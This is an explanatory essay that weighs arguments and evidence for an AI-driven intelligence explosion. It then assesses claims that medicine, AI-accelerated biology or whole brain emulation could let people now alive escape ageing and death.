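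More recent arguments depend less on a single comparison. They begin with a standard economic model of research, which Ord sets out. In this model the rate of progress is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 because the easiest ideas go first. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is slower than exponential.

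Now suppose AI systems do the research, and A is their efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Growth can then accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find, because the research force grows fast enough to compensate.

This model increases the number of researchers but not their quality, so, as Ord remarks, it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable if both kinds of improvement are available. But researchers who share the same blind spots might never make some discoveries, however many of them there are.

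In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that the feedback could occur outside software too. AI could also design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more chips and factories. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software first, then chip design, then construction and manufacturing, with the earlier loops still running when the later ones start. This gives three possible explosions. The last column of the table gives their estimates of how much each would add to effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) before it reached physical limits.

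| Explosion | Work that AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months to bring new designs into factories and print enough chips | About 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
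| Full-stack | Software, chip design, and building chips and factories | Years to build a chip factory | About 90% | A further 10⁵-fold, or far more with solar power from space |

The odds rise down the table because each explosion includes the loops above it. The full-stack loop can also accelerate because robots that can build robots and their factories can keep doubling their number at a steady rate, and any improvement in robot design makes the next doubling faster. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already automated the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower than these odds.

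For software, one estimate is that each doubling of research input yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if this return, which is λ divided by β in the economic model above, exceeds 1. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before at a return of 1.2, 39% less at the top of the range, and almost three times as long at the bottom. The best guess is that progress would accelerate, but the range includes both a rapid explosion and a quick halt.

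Davidson and colleagues count a large jump in the pace of progress as an "intelligence explosion" even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards. Which feedback loop drives the explosion also matters to anyone hoping to live to see the benefits. A software explosion could happen within a few years of full automation, while one that depends on new factories and robots would take longer to get going.

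### The case against

The oldest objection is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more researchers. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms likewise don't show that the stock of ideas alone produces self-sustaining acceleration. AIs that do research could make up for this by growing in number, as in the economic model, but whether they would multiply fast enough depends on the return to research, which the estimates leave very uncertain.

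El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the evidence so far counts against an intelligence explosion. He wrote in November 2025 that no system had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and that experiments designed to produce it had yielded modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. He also observed that annual spending on AI research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over about five years, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

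The MMLU comparison is weak evidence. Scores on a multiple-choice test can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink near that limit, whatever is happening to the underlying ability. The point about experiments is stronger, but it concerns systems that were only partly automated. The models of an explosion predict acceleration once AI does most of the research, which is consistent with modest effects before then.

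Another group of objections concerns computing power. Researchers need it to run experiments, which take up most of the machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If research needs ideas and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for machines. Economists have tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but the results are inconclusive.

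Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where T is the computing power used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If T is 100, improving the algorithms from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Improving them further does nothing unless T also increases. Real algorithms are surely less dependent on scale than this, but there is good evidence that much past algorithmic progress has helped mainly at large scale.

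Progress can also stall because AI is better at some parts of AI development than at others. Suppose AI can improve the processes that make up half the cost of building a model, but not the rest. Even if AI makes those processes free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because of whatever AI has not improved. Some components also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only double in efficiency.

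One reply to these objections is that computing power need not stay fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, and the chip loops could eventually supply the hardware without human labour. But both routes are slower than software improvements, and they depend on investors to provide the money and communities to accept the buildings. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

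Another worry is how a self-improving system would verify its improvements. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) considers a model that produces the training data for its successor. If the successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training gives a copy, while imperfect training gives a different model but nothing in the procedure makes it a better one. And if the same model proposes a change and scores it, a high score may show only that the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

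This is a good argument against a model improving by learning only from itself, but AI research can also use outside checks. An AI system can run a program to see if it works, check a proof, or train a small model and measure how well it does. Zenil and colleagues accept that a system with such checks could improve without much human help. They add that checking becomes the bottleneck once proposals are easy to generate. That makes the objections about computing power more serious, because the only convincing test of a new training method may be a large and slow training run.

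The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the growth assumptions themselves. In a 2024 paper, he argues that new ideas becoming harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits all give reason to expect growth to slow, and that advocates of an explosion have not provided evidence to match the size of the claim. A trend has to continue for a long time to take machines from roughly human ability to something vastly greater, and few trends last that long. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth (p above 1) is a strong assumption.

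Defenders can answer that an explosion does not have to last very long by that standard. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software efficiency has room to improve 10¹³-fold, or about 43 doublings. Even if acceleration failed after the first ten, efficiency would have risen a thousandfold. Thorstad's critique therefore weakens confident claims of a mathematical singularity more than it weakens the possibility of a large, finite burst. But he is right to place the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, since nobody has yet shown that acceleration would last even ten doublings.

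### What the measurements show so far

To judge whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration yet, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. On their estimate, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
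3. The response of research to capability is the percentage by which one extra point on the index raises research productivity. This is the quantity that they know least about, so they work out how large it would have to be.

AI progress would sustain itself if each one-point gain in a model's score made research about 15% more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency would double research effort, enough to produce the next doubling. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the new model made its research 15% more productive.

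Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic published the result in its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released its coding tool in February 2025, it was not clear that AI helped at all. The index has since risen by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

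On these figures, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. If it stayed at that level, the feedback would amplify progress from other sources but not replace them. An outside improvement that would have doubled efficiency by itself would lead to about 2.3 doublings in total.

Each number in this calculation is uncertain, and the errors could go either way. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A gain of 2 would cut the figure to about 4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues took the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training, and they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. Using that estimate, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold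 to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would push the threshold back up.

An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If AI had doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the rate over the last four would be about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the response has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

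Favaro and Clark's other evidence suggests at least that AI's role in AI research is growing quickly. They reported that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When they compared people and AI systems on decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

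None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be merging longer code, or code for less valuable projects. The hundredfold increase shows how much OpenAI is now willing to spend on AI labour, but it is an increase in a share, and the company did not give the starting share. The companies also produced the figures themselves and have an interest in appearing to be ahead. The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant, because choosing what to try is the part of research that many people expect to be hardest for AI.

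### What AI researchers expect

For a paper published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about the argument that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 29% of those who answered thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the chances at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

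Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

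Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said that confident predictions of failure had repeatedly turned out wrong. Academics said that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company, which probably explains some of the difference.

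These interviews don't measure any change in opinion since 2017. Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and invited some because of their writing about self-improvement. They also defined an explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, without requiring the tenfold speed-up used in the earlier survey.

Forecasts of specific events are more useful, though they too concern different things. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions on other subjects, estimated the chance that effective compute would start to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark and the superforecasters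 could both be right, because a system that can build its successor unaided may not build it any faster than people would.

### What would settle the matter

Even an accurate measurement of the feedback loop at one point in time could not settle whether AI progress would run away. Ord explains that whether growth runs to infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so feedback that is strong or weak today might not stay that way. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on Elo, the usual rating system, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

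Algorithmic efficiency avoids part of this problem because a doubling has a clear meaning, which is the same performance for half the computing power. An organisation could settle the question by letting AI systems do its research, holding its human staff and computing power fixed, and timing each doubling of efficiency. AI-driven progress would be sustaining its own acceleration if each doubling took less time than the one before, and slowing down if each took longer.

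Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, so outsiders will probably have to estimate what would have happened with fixed inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest trials that measure how much a more capable model adds to research. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times. To conclude that progress was running away, outsiders would need to see several doublings in a row, along with evidence on how far the loop time can still fall. A feedback factor that starts at 1.1 and falls slightly each round looks like a runaway process for the first six rounds.

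## The view that medicine could keep living people from ageing

Some people expect medicine to defeat ageing soon enough to save people alive now. They give two reasons. One is that progress can come in stages, with each treatment keeping people alive until a better one arrives. The other is that AI systems could take over biological research and do decades of work in a few years. Many of them accept both reasons, but the first doesn't depend on AI.

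### Gaining time in stages

In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) argued that medicine could overcome ageing in stages. He expected the first treatments to repair only some of the damage of ageing, but even a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients about 20 more years. Researchers would use those years to develop better treatments, which might add another 30%, and so on. Patients wouldn't need a complete cure as long as the benefits of each treatment lasted until the next one was available.

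Longevity escape velocity is the pace of progress at which this works. Consider a 60-year-old who can expect 22 more years. Each calendar year uses up one of them, and medicine gives back g years. After t years, the person has

22 − (1 − g)t

years left. If g is 0.2, the remaining time shrinks by 0.8 years every year and runs out at age 87.5, instead of 82. If g is 1.2, the remaining time grows, to 24 years at age 70 and 26 at age 80. Kurzweil, according to TIME, thinks that medicine now gives back about four months a year. At that rate the person would live to 93.

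Medicine doesn't have to reach escape velocity at once. If g stays at 0.2 until the person is 75 and then jumps to 1.2, they still have ten expected years left, and that number grows from then on. A jump when they are 88 comes too late. These are averages, and some people with ten expected years left will die within two or three.

De Grey also expressed the idea in terms of the yearly risk of death, which rises by about 10% with each year of age at the ages when most people die. If medicine also cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, the two changes would roughly cancel. Suppose someone's risk is 1% at age 60. By 90 it would be about 17% if medicine did not improve, about 10% if the risk at each age fell by 2% a year, and 0.7% if it fell by 10% a year.

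Keeping the risk of death constant would not restore the low risk of youth. A 60-year-old whose annual risk stayed at 1% could expect another 100 years, but an 85-year-old whose risk stayed at 10% could expect only ten. The 1,400-year life expectancy discussed earlier would require treatments that returned the risk to that of someone in their early twenties.

De Grey therefore expected a sharp divide between people of nearly the same age. Those who got the first treatments just in time would already be frail and would probably outlive their parents by no more than 20 or 30 years. Slightly younger people would never become frail. If the risk of death at every age kept falling by 10% a year, he thought, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

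The weak point is the assumption that the next treatment will always arrive in time. Twenty years is not long in medicine, and de Grey thought that the first treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and could be 100 years away. Later treatments would also have to repair the damage that earlier ones missed, which may be the hardest to repair. He replied that research would intensify once people saw that rejuvenation worked, and that researchers would find and fix new problems well before they killed anyone. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, de Grey (2007) accepted that full control over ageing would almost certainly take centuries. He thought that treatments giving middle-aged people 30 extra youthful years would have much the same effect as full control, and that these were only a few decades away.

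### Repairing damage instead of slowing it

Many gerontologists in 2004 hoped to slow ageing with drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet, which lengthens life in rodents. De Grey preferred to repair the damage already done, because this could add more years. Suppose, for illustration, that a body gains 1.25 units of damage a year and fails at 100 units, so that people die at 80. A 60-year-old has 75 units of damage and 20 years left. A drug that slows the build-up by a fifth would give this person 25 years instead. A treatment that removes half the existing damage would give them 50, and doctors could repeat it.

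In this example, if doctors can completely remove half of the types of damage but can't treat the rest, the patient still dies by age 160, because the untreated damage builds up at 0.625 units a year. To keep the patient alive longer, they need treatments for the remaining types.

De Grey therefore tried to list every type of damage that might contribute to ageing. He arrived at seven categories and proposed a repair for each.

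| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body does not replace them | Supply stem cells, or stimulate the remaining cells to divide |
| Harmful cells fail to die | Kill them with drugs or the immune system |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus cause cancer | Delete the genes that let tumours divide without limit |
| Mutations build up in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy | Put working copies of the affected genes in the nucleus |
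| Waste collects inside cells | Add microbial enzymes that can digest it |
| Waste collects between cells | Vaccinate, so that the immune system removes it |
| Proteins between cells bond together and stiffen | Break the bonds with drugs |

De Grey argued that these repairs needed no further conceptual breakthroughs, but some would still be very hard to carry out. For instance, healthy stem cells also need the genes that let tumours keep dividing, so doctors who deleted those genes would have to resupply the patient with stem cells for life.

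De Grey later estimated, in *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), that such repairs would together cut the risk of death from age-related causes to about the present risk from bacterial infections.

He also proposed a test in which researchers would take mice from a long-lived strain, begin treatment two-thirds of the way through their normal lives, and triple the time they had left. In 2004 he thought this was very likely to be achieved within ten years if the work received perhaps $100 million a year. Nobody had produced such mice by 2014, though his programme received far less money than that.

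According to a profile in MIT Technology Review, de Grey thought at 41 that success in people was possible in as little as 25 years, in time for him to benefit. By 2021 he put the chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036 at 50%. The earlier figure was the soonest he thought success possible, so the later estimate isn't necessarily a delay.

### The proposed treatments

**Clearing senescent cells.** A cell can stop dividing for good when its DNA is badly damaged or it has divided too many times. Biologists call such a cell senescent. Ceasing to divide protects against cancer, but the cell also resists the process by which damaged cells normally destroy themselves, and it releases substances that inflame the tissue around it. A young immune system removes most senescent cells, but they build up in old age.

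Drugs called senolytics kill senescent cells by blocking the proteins that keep them alive. Since senescent cells take time to build up again, a patient might need only occasional courses. But some of these cells help wounds to heal, so a drug that killed them all could do harm. Killing senescent cells also does not replace lost cells or repair DNA in the cells that remain.

**Partial reprogramming.** Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA. A skin cell differs from a nerve cell because chemical marks on the DNA, and the way the cell packs it, determine which genes are active. These patterns gradually change with age. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes could return an adult mouse cell to a state like that of an embryonic stem cell, which can become almost any type of cell.

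Fully reprogramming cells inside a body would be disastrous, because heart cells would stop being heart cells and some cells would form tumours. In partial reprogramming, researchers deliver the genes, often in a virus, and use a drug to switch them on briefly. They hope that the cell regains a youthful pattern of gene activity before it loses its identity. The right duration may differ between cell types. Even a perfect reset would not undo mutations or loosen stiffened protein between cells.

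**Replacing organs.** A surgeon who replaces a failing organ doesn't need to know what went wrong inside it. Donor organs are scarce, so researchers are trying to use organs from genetically edited pigs or grow new ones from a patient's own cells. To grow one, they would turn skin or blood cells into stem cells, turn those into the cell types the organ needs, and let them grow on a scaffold of the right shape. Machines can also do an organ's work. Kurzweil, who has diabetes, told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that he uses an external artificial pancreas that measures his glucose and calculates how much insulin he needs.

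Replacement is least promising for the brain because a person given a new brain, unlike one given a new liver, would not be the same person. Doctors would therefore have to repair the brain or replace it a little at a time. Blood vessels and the immune system are also difficult to replace because they run through the whole body.

**Cell-repair machines.** The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more general solution in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Machines the size of bacteria or smaller would enter a cell, identify its molecules, compare its structure with that of a healthy cell, and rebuild the faulty parts molecule by molecule. Robert Freitas later designed specific medical machines, including the chromallocyte, which would enter a cell's nucleus and replace its chromosomes with a corrected set.

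The repair would take billions of machines, but they would take up little space. An adult body has roughly 36 trillion cells. If one machine took an hour to repair a cell, 50 billion machines could treat the whole body in a month, and if they were the size of bacteria, they would all fit into a drop of water. The hard part is building even one, because nobody can assemble a complex machine with nearly every atom in its intended place. Engineers would also need to control billions of them inside a living person, which nobody can do either.

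### Kurzweil's bridges

Kurzweil's plan for living people also comes in stages, which he calls bridges. In books written with the physician Terry Grossman, he starts with diet, exercise and existing medicine, which are meant to keep people alive until biotechnology provides better treatments. Nanorobots come next, followed by backup copies of the mind.

Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, expects medical nanorobots in the 2030s. They would kill pathogens and adjust the levels of hormones, oxygen, nutrients and toxins in the blood, doing the work of most organs apart from the heart and brain. He writes that by the end of that decade they will let us largely overcome disease and ageing. This claim goes well beyond the functions he describes. Regulating the blood might cure diabetes, but most of the damage in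 de Grey's list is inside cells or in the material between them. To overcome ageing, the nanorobots would have to do something like the repair work Drexler imagined.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines next. They would connect the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in complex thought, to faster digital models of it in the cloud. The digital part would grow until it did most of the thinking and could simulate the biological part. People could then back up their whole minds. He thinks this will become realistic as the singularity approaches in the mid-2040s.

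Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, has hardly changed. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode traces it to his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. His dates for longevity escape velocity vary more. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, he said that by 2029 a "diligent" person would get back a full year for each year that passed. The extract from his book, published the same year, gives "around 2030" for the most diligent and informed people. PC Gamer quotes him as expecting it in the early 2030s, and *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his recent statements, gives "around 2032".

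The differences are small, and some may depend on whether he means the most careful people or everyone. But if, by his figures, medicine was giving back four months of life a year in 2024, that gain would have to triple within five years to meet the 2029 date.

He also got a more specific forecast wrong. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter on his ideas, reports his 2009 claim that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

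Kurzweil stops short of promising that people will live forever. When the host of Science Friday recalled that he had once imagined this, he answered that it was not exactly what he was saying, and described escape velocity instead. In remarks quoted by PC Gamer, he concedes that "there are still accidents", but says that a person's probability of dying will not increase from year to year. That would help a young person far more than it would help Kurzweil, who will be 82 in 2030. An American man at that age has a roughly 7% chance of dying within the year, and if Kurzweil's risk stayed at that level, he could expect to live about 14 more years.

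Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) highlights Kurzweil's claim that the first person who will live to 1,000 may already be alive. The claim implies less about an ordinary person's chances than it seems to. If eight billion people each faced a constant 1% risk of death a year, they would live only another century on average, but about half a million would still be alive after 950 years.

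### AI as the biologist

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, makes the main case that AI could do the science. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at ten to a hundred times human speed, and calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies could design experiments and run them through laboratory robots or human assistants.

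To work out how much such a system would speed up biology, Amodei considers the marginal returns to intelligence. More intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force with plenty of pilots but few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five such limits.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can start.
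- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have many good theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and rules on clinical trials.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei thinks biology still has high returns to intelligence, because a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing and genome sequencing, drive most of its progress. He guesses that about one discovery of this importance happens each year, and he gives three reasons for thinking that better researchers would make more of them. The same few scientists often make several. Many discoveries could have come earlier; scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before they used it for general gene editing. Successful projects are often small ones that nobody expected much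 from, so money does not seem to be the main limit.

He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in that time but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because many lines of research can run side by side while the steps within each take time.

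Even so, a tenfold gain would be hard to achieve. Suppose a project takes ten years, three of them spent waiting for experiments. If AI reduced all the other work to nothing, the project would still take three years, a gain of little more than threefold. For a tenfold gain, waiting must take up no more than a tenth of the original time, or AI must reduce the number of experiments needed. Amodei expects AI to choose experiments better and perhaps to replace some work on animals with cell models or simulations. His estimate depends on how much these changes can reduce the time spent waiting.

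The last item on his list of likely results is a doubling of the human lifespan. Average life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and he expects a compressed twenty-first century to double it again, to 150. He adds that drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live 200 years. He thinks we might attain escape velocity only after lifespans reach 150. Most people now alive could then live as long as they want, though he says there is "no guarantee this is biologically possible".

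This is the weakest of his medical forecasts. He admits that most of the last century's gain in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths, mainly in childhood, so it does not show that anyone can slow ageing. He assumes that the trend will continue by other means. The evidence from rats may not apply to humans either. De Grey, who is optimistic about extending life, argued that treatments imitating a low-calorie diet would lengthen life by a smaller proportion in long-lived species than in short-lived ones.

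It is also hard to know whether a treatment works. If a drug let 40-year-olds live to 150, it would take more than a century to observe the full result. Amodei thinks researchers most need a reliable biological marker of ageing, one that still tracks health when people design drugs to improve the marker. He notes that we might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he considers without knowing we had done so.

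### What Amodei and Hassabis have said since

Amodei repeated the lifespan forecast at Davos in January 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes him saying that a doubling was "not at all crazy" and might come in five to ten years. A year later, Fortune (2026) reports, he wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. The five-to-ten-year period would then begin by early 2028.

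In July 2026 Amodei told STAT, a medical news site, that AI was not yet producing the ten years of scientific progress a year he had predicted, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed limits in current AI, in researchers' ability to use it, and in the infrastructure around research.

He remained just as confident that most human disease could be cured. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* quotes an August post in which he said this would be possible in "~5-10 years". Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* reports that he said in a video for investors on 10 November that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

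The deadline was about the same as in 2024, when he suggested that an aggressive timeline would bring these advances by 2031 to 2036. But he left out some of the qualifications in his 2024 essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He was also now speaking to prospective investors in Anthropic. The company's prospectus said only that AI had the potential to speed up medicine and might cure these diseases.

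Drug developers were not persuaded. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic quotes Dave Ricks, head of Eli Lilly, who called the prospect amazing but "not likely". Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called such timelines "complete BS" and said that Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug by itself. In *Can AI cure cancer?*, Constantin (2026) reports that doctors also rejected the timeline. Vertex's experience is evidence about the tools it tried, which fell far short of a country of geniuses. But the objection that human trials take years would apply to geniuses too.

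Hassabis's case starts with AlphaFold, a system from his company, Google DeepMind, that predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. Working out a single structure in a laboratory could take years. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* summarises an April 2025 interview in which he said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. CBS reported his belief that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, though VentureBeat quotes his words in the same interview as "one day maybe". He also runs Isomorphic, a company that hopes to solve all disease with AI.

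A protein's structure helps chemists find a molecule that will bind to it, but they can't learn from it whether blocking that protein will cure the patient or what else the molecule will do in the body. So a large cut in design time might mean a much smaller cut in the time before patients get a drug. News reports in November 2026 still attributed the same medical forecasts to Hassabis, but his forecast for AGI had changed. In the 2025 interview he had put it five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he thought it possible within four.

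Neither man's forecasts about disease imply that people could live indefinitely, because a person could avoid cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease and still grow weaker every year. Only Amodei's forecast of a doubled lifespan, possibly followed by escape velocity, concerns ageing itself.

### Which claims need an intelligence explosion

De Grey's programme doesn't require AI. In his 2004 paper, he asks for money and decades of laboratory work. Researchers are already working on senolytics, partial reprogramming and replacement organs, and AI could help them by suggesting molecules or finding patterns in data. If these treatments succeeded, people now alive could live longer even if AI never became able to improve itself.

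Amodei's forecast requires far more capable AI, but not a runaway process. Companies could build his "country of geniuses" through ordinary progress, even if each gain in AI produced only a smaller further gain. He thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because experiments and other outside limits will eventually determine the pace of progress. If he is right, an intelligence explosion that made AI a thousand times more capable than these geniuses might do little more for medicine than they could.

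Kurzweil's dates for escape velocity depend on biological simulators being good enough by the end of the 2020s to produce some of the safety and efficacy data in hours. They can't depend on the singularity, which he expects well after them. He expects mind backups only as the singularity approaches, and that prediction relies much more on continued acceleration.

Cell-repair machines are the proposed treatment most likely to need an intelligence explosion. Nobody has a working method for building them, and designing them might take human engineers centuries. A superintelligence might design them much sooner, especially if it could do most of the work by calculation and needed few experiments. Drexler expected AI to automate much of engineering. But he and Freitas also assumed that such machines are physically possible, and if they are wrong, even a superintelligence could not build them.

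## The view that people could survive as digital minds

Even perfect medicine would leave a person with a single brain, which a fire or a car crash could destroy. Supporters of whole brain emulation hope that the person could live on as a computer model of that brain, with backup copies. This would work only if engineers could build the model and if the model would be the same person, or at least a continuation that the person has reason to want.

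### From a brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the roadmap that researchers still use as a reference. The steps below follow it, with some details from current practice.

1. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals so that its fine structure does not decay.
2. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
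3. Software follows every nerve fibre from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron (nerve cell) signals to another. People correct its mistakes.
4. Researchers infer from the images how each neuron and synapse behaves, for instance how strong a signal it passes on.
5. A computer runs the resulting model.
6. Engineers connect the model to a robot, or to a simulated body in a simulated world, so that it can sense and act.

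Slicing destroys the brain, so the person must already be dead or must die in the process. Sandberg and Bostrom expected little trouble with the last step, simulating a body and convincing surroundings, because it would take a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain. A new emulation might still have to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

They also distinguished an emulation from a simulation. Let x(t) be the complete state of a brain at one moment, and I(t) the signals arriving from the senses. The next state follows by some rule f:

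x(t + 1) = f(x(t), I(t))

A simulation only has to produce the same behaviour as the brain, whereas an emulation has to produce it for the same reasons, by following the same rule f at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

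Even a good emulation would soon diverge from the original, because small differences can grow quickly in networks of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it behave as the person might have if the random noise in their brain had been slightly different.

Engineers could carry out this plan without understanding how the brain produces thought. They would need a list of the brain's parts, the connections between them, and a rule for how each part responds. But the plan works only if there is a level of detail below which the brain's workings can be summarised without changing what happens above. Computers have such a level, since you can predict what a program will do from its logic without tracking the electric currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids have no such level, because their smallest movements affect the largest. If brains also lack one, whole brain emulation may be impossible.

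The level of detail also determines how much computing power an emulation needs. The table shows some of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain running at normal speed. The last column gives the years in which they expected a million dollars to buy enough processing power, based on the trend for supercomputers and on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Expected years |
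|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 or 2023 |
| The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 or 2087 |
| Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048 or 2093 |
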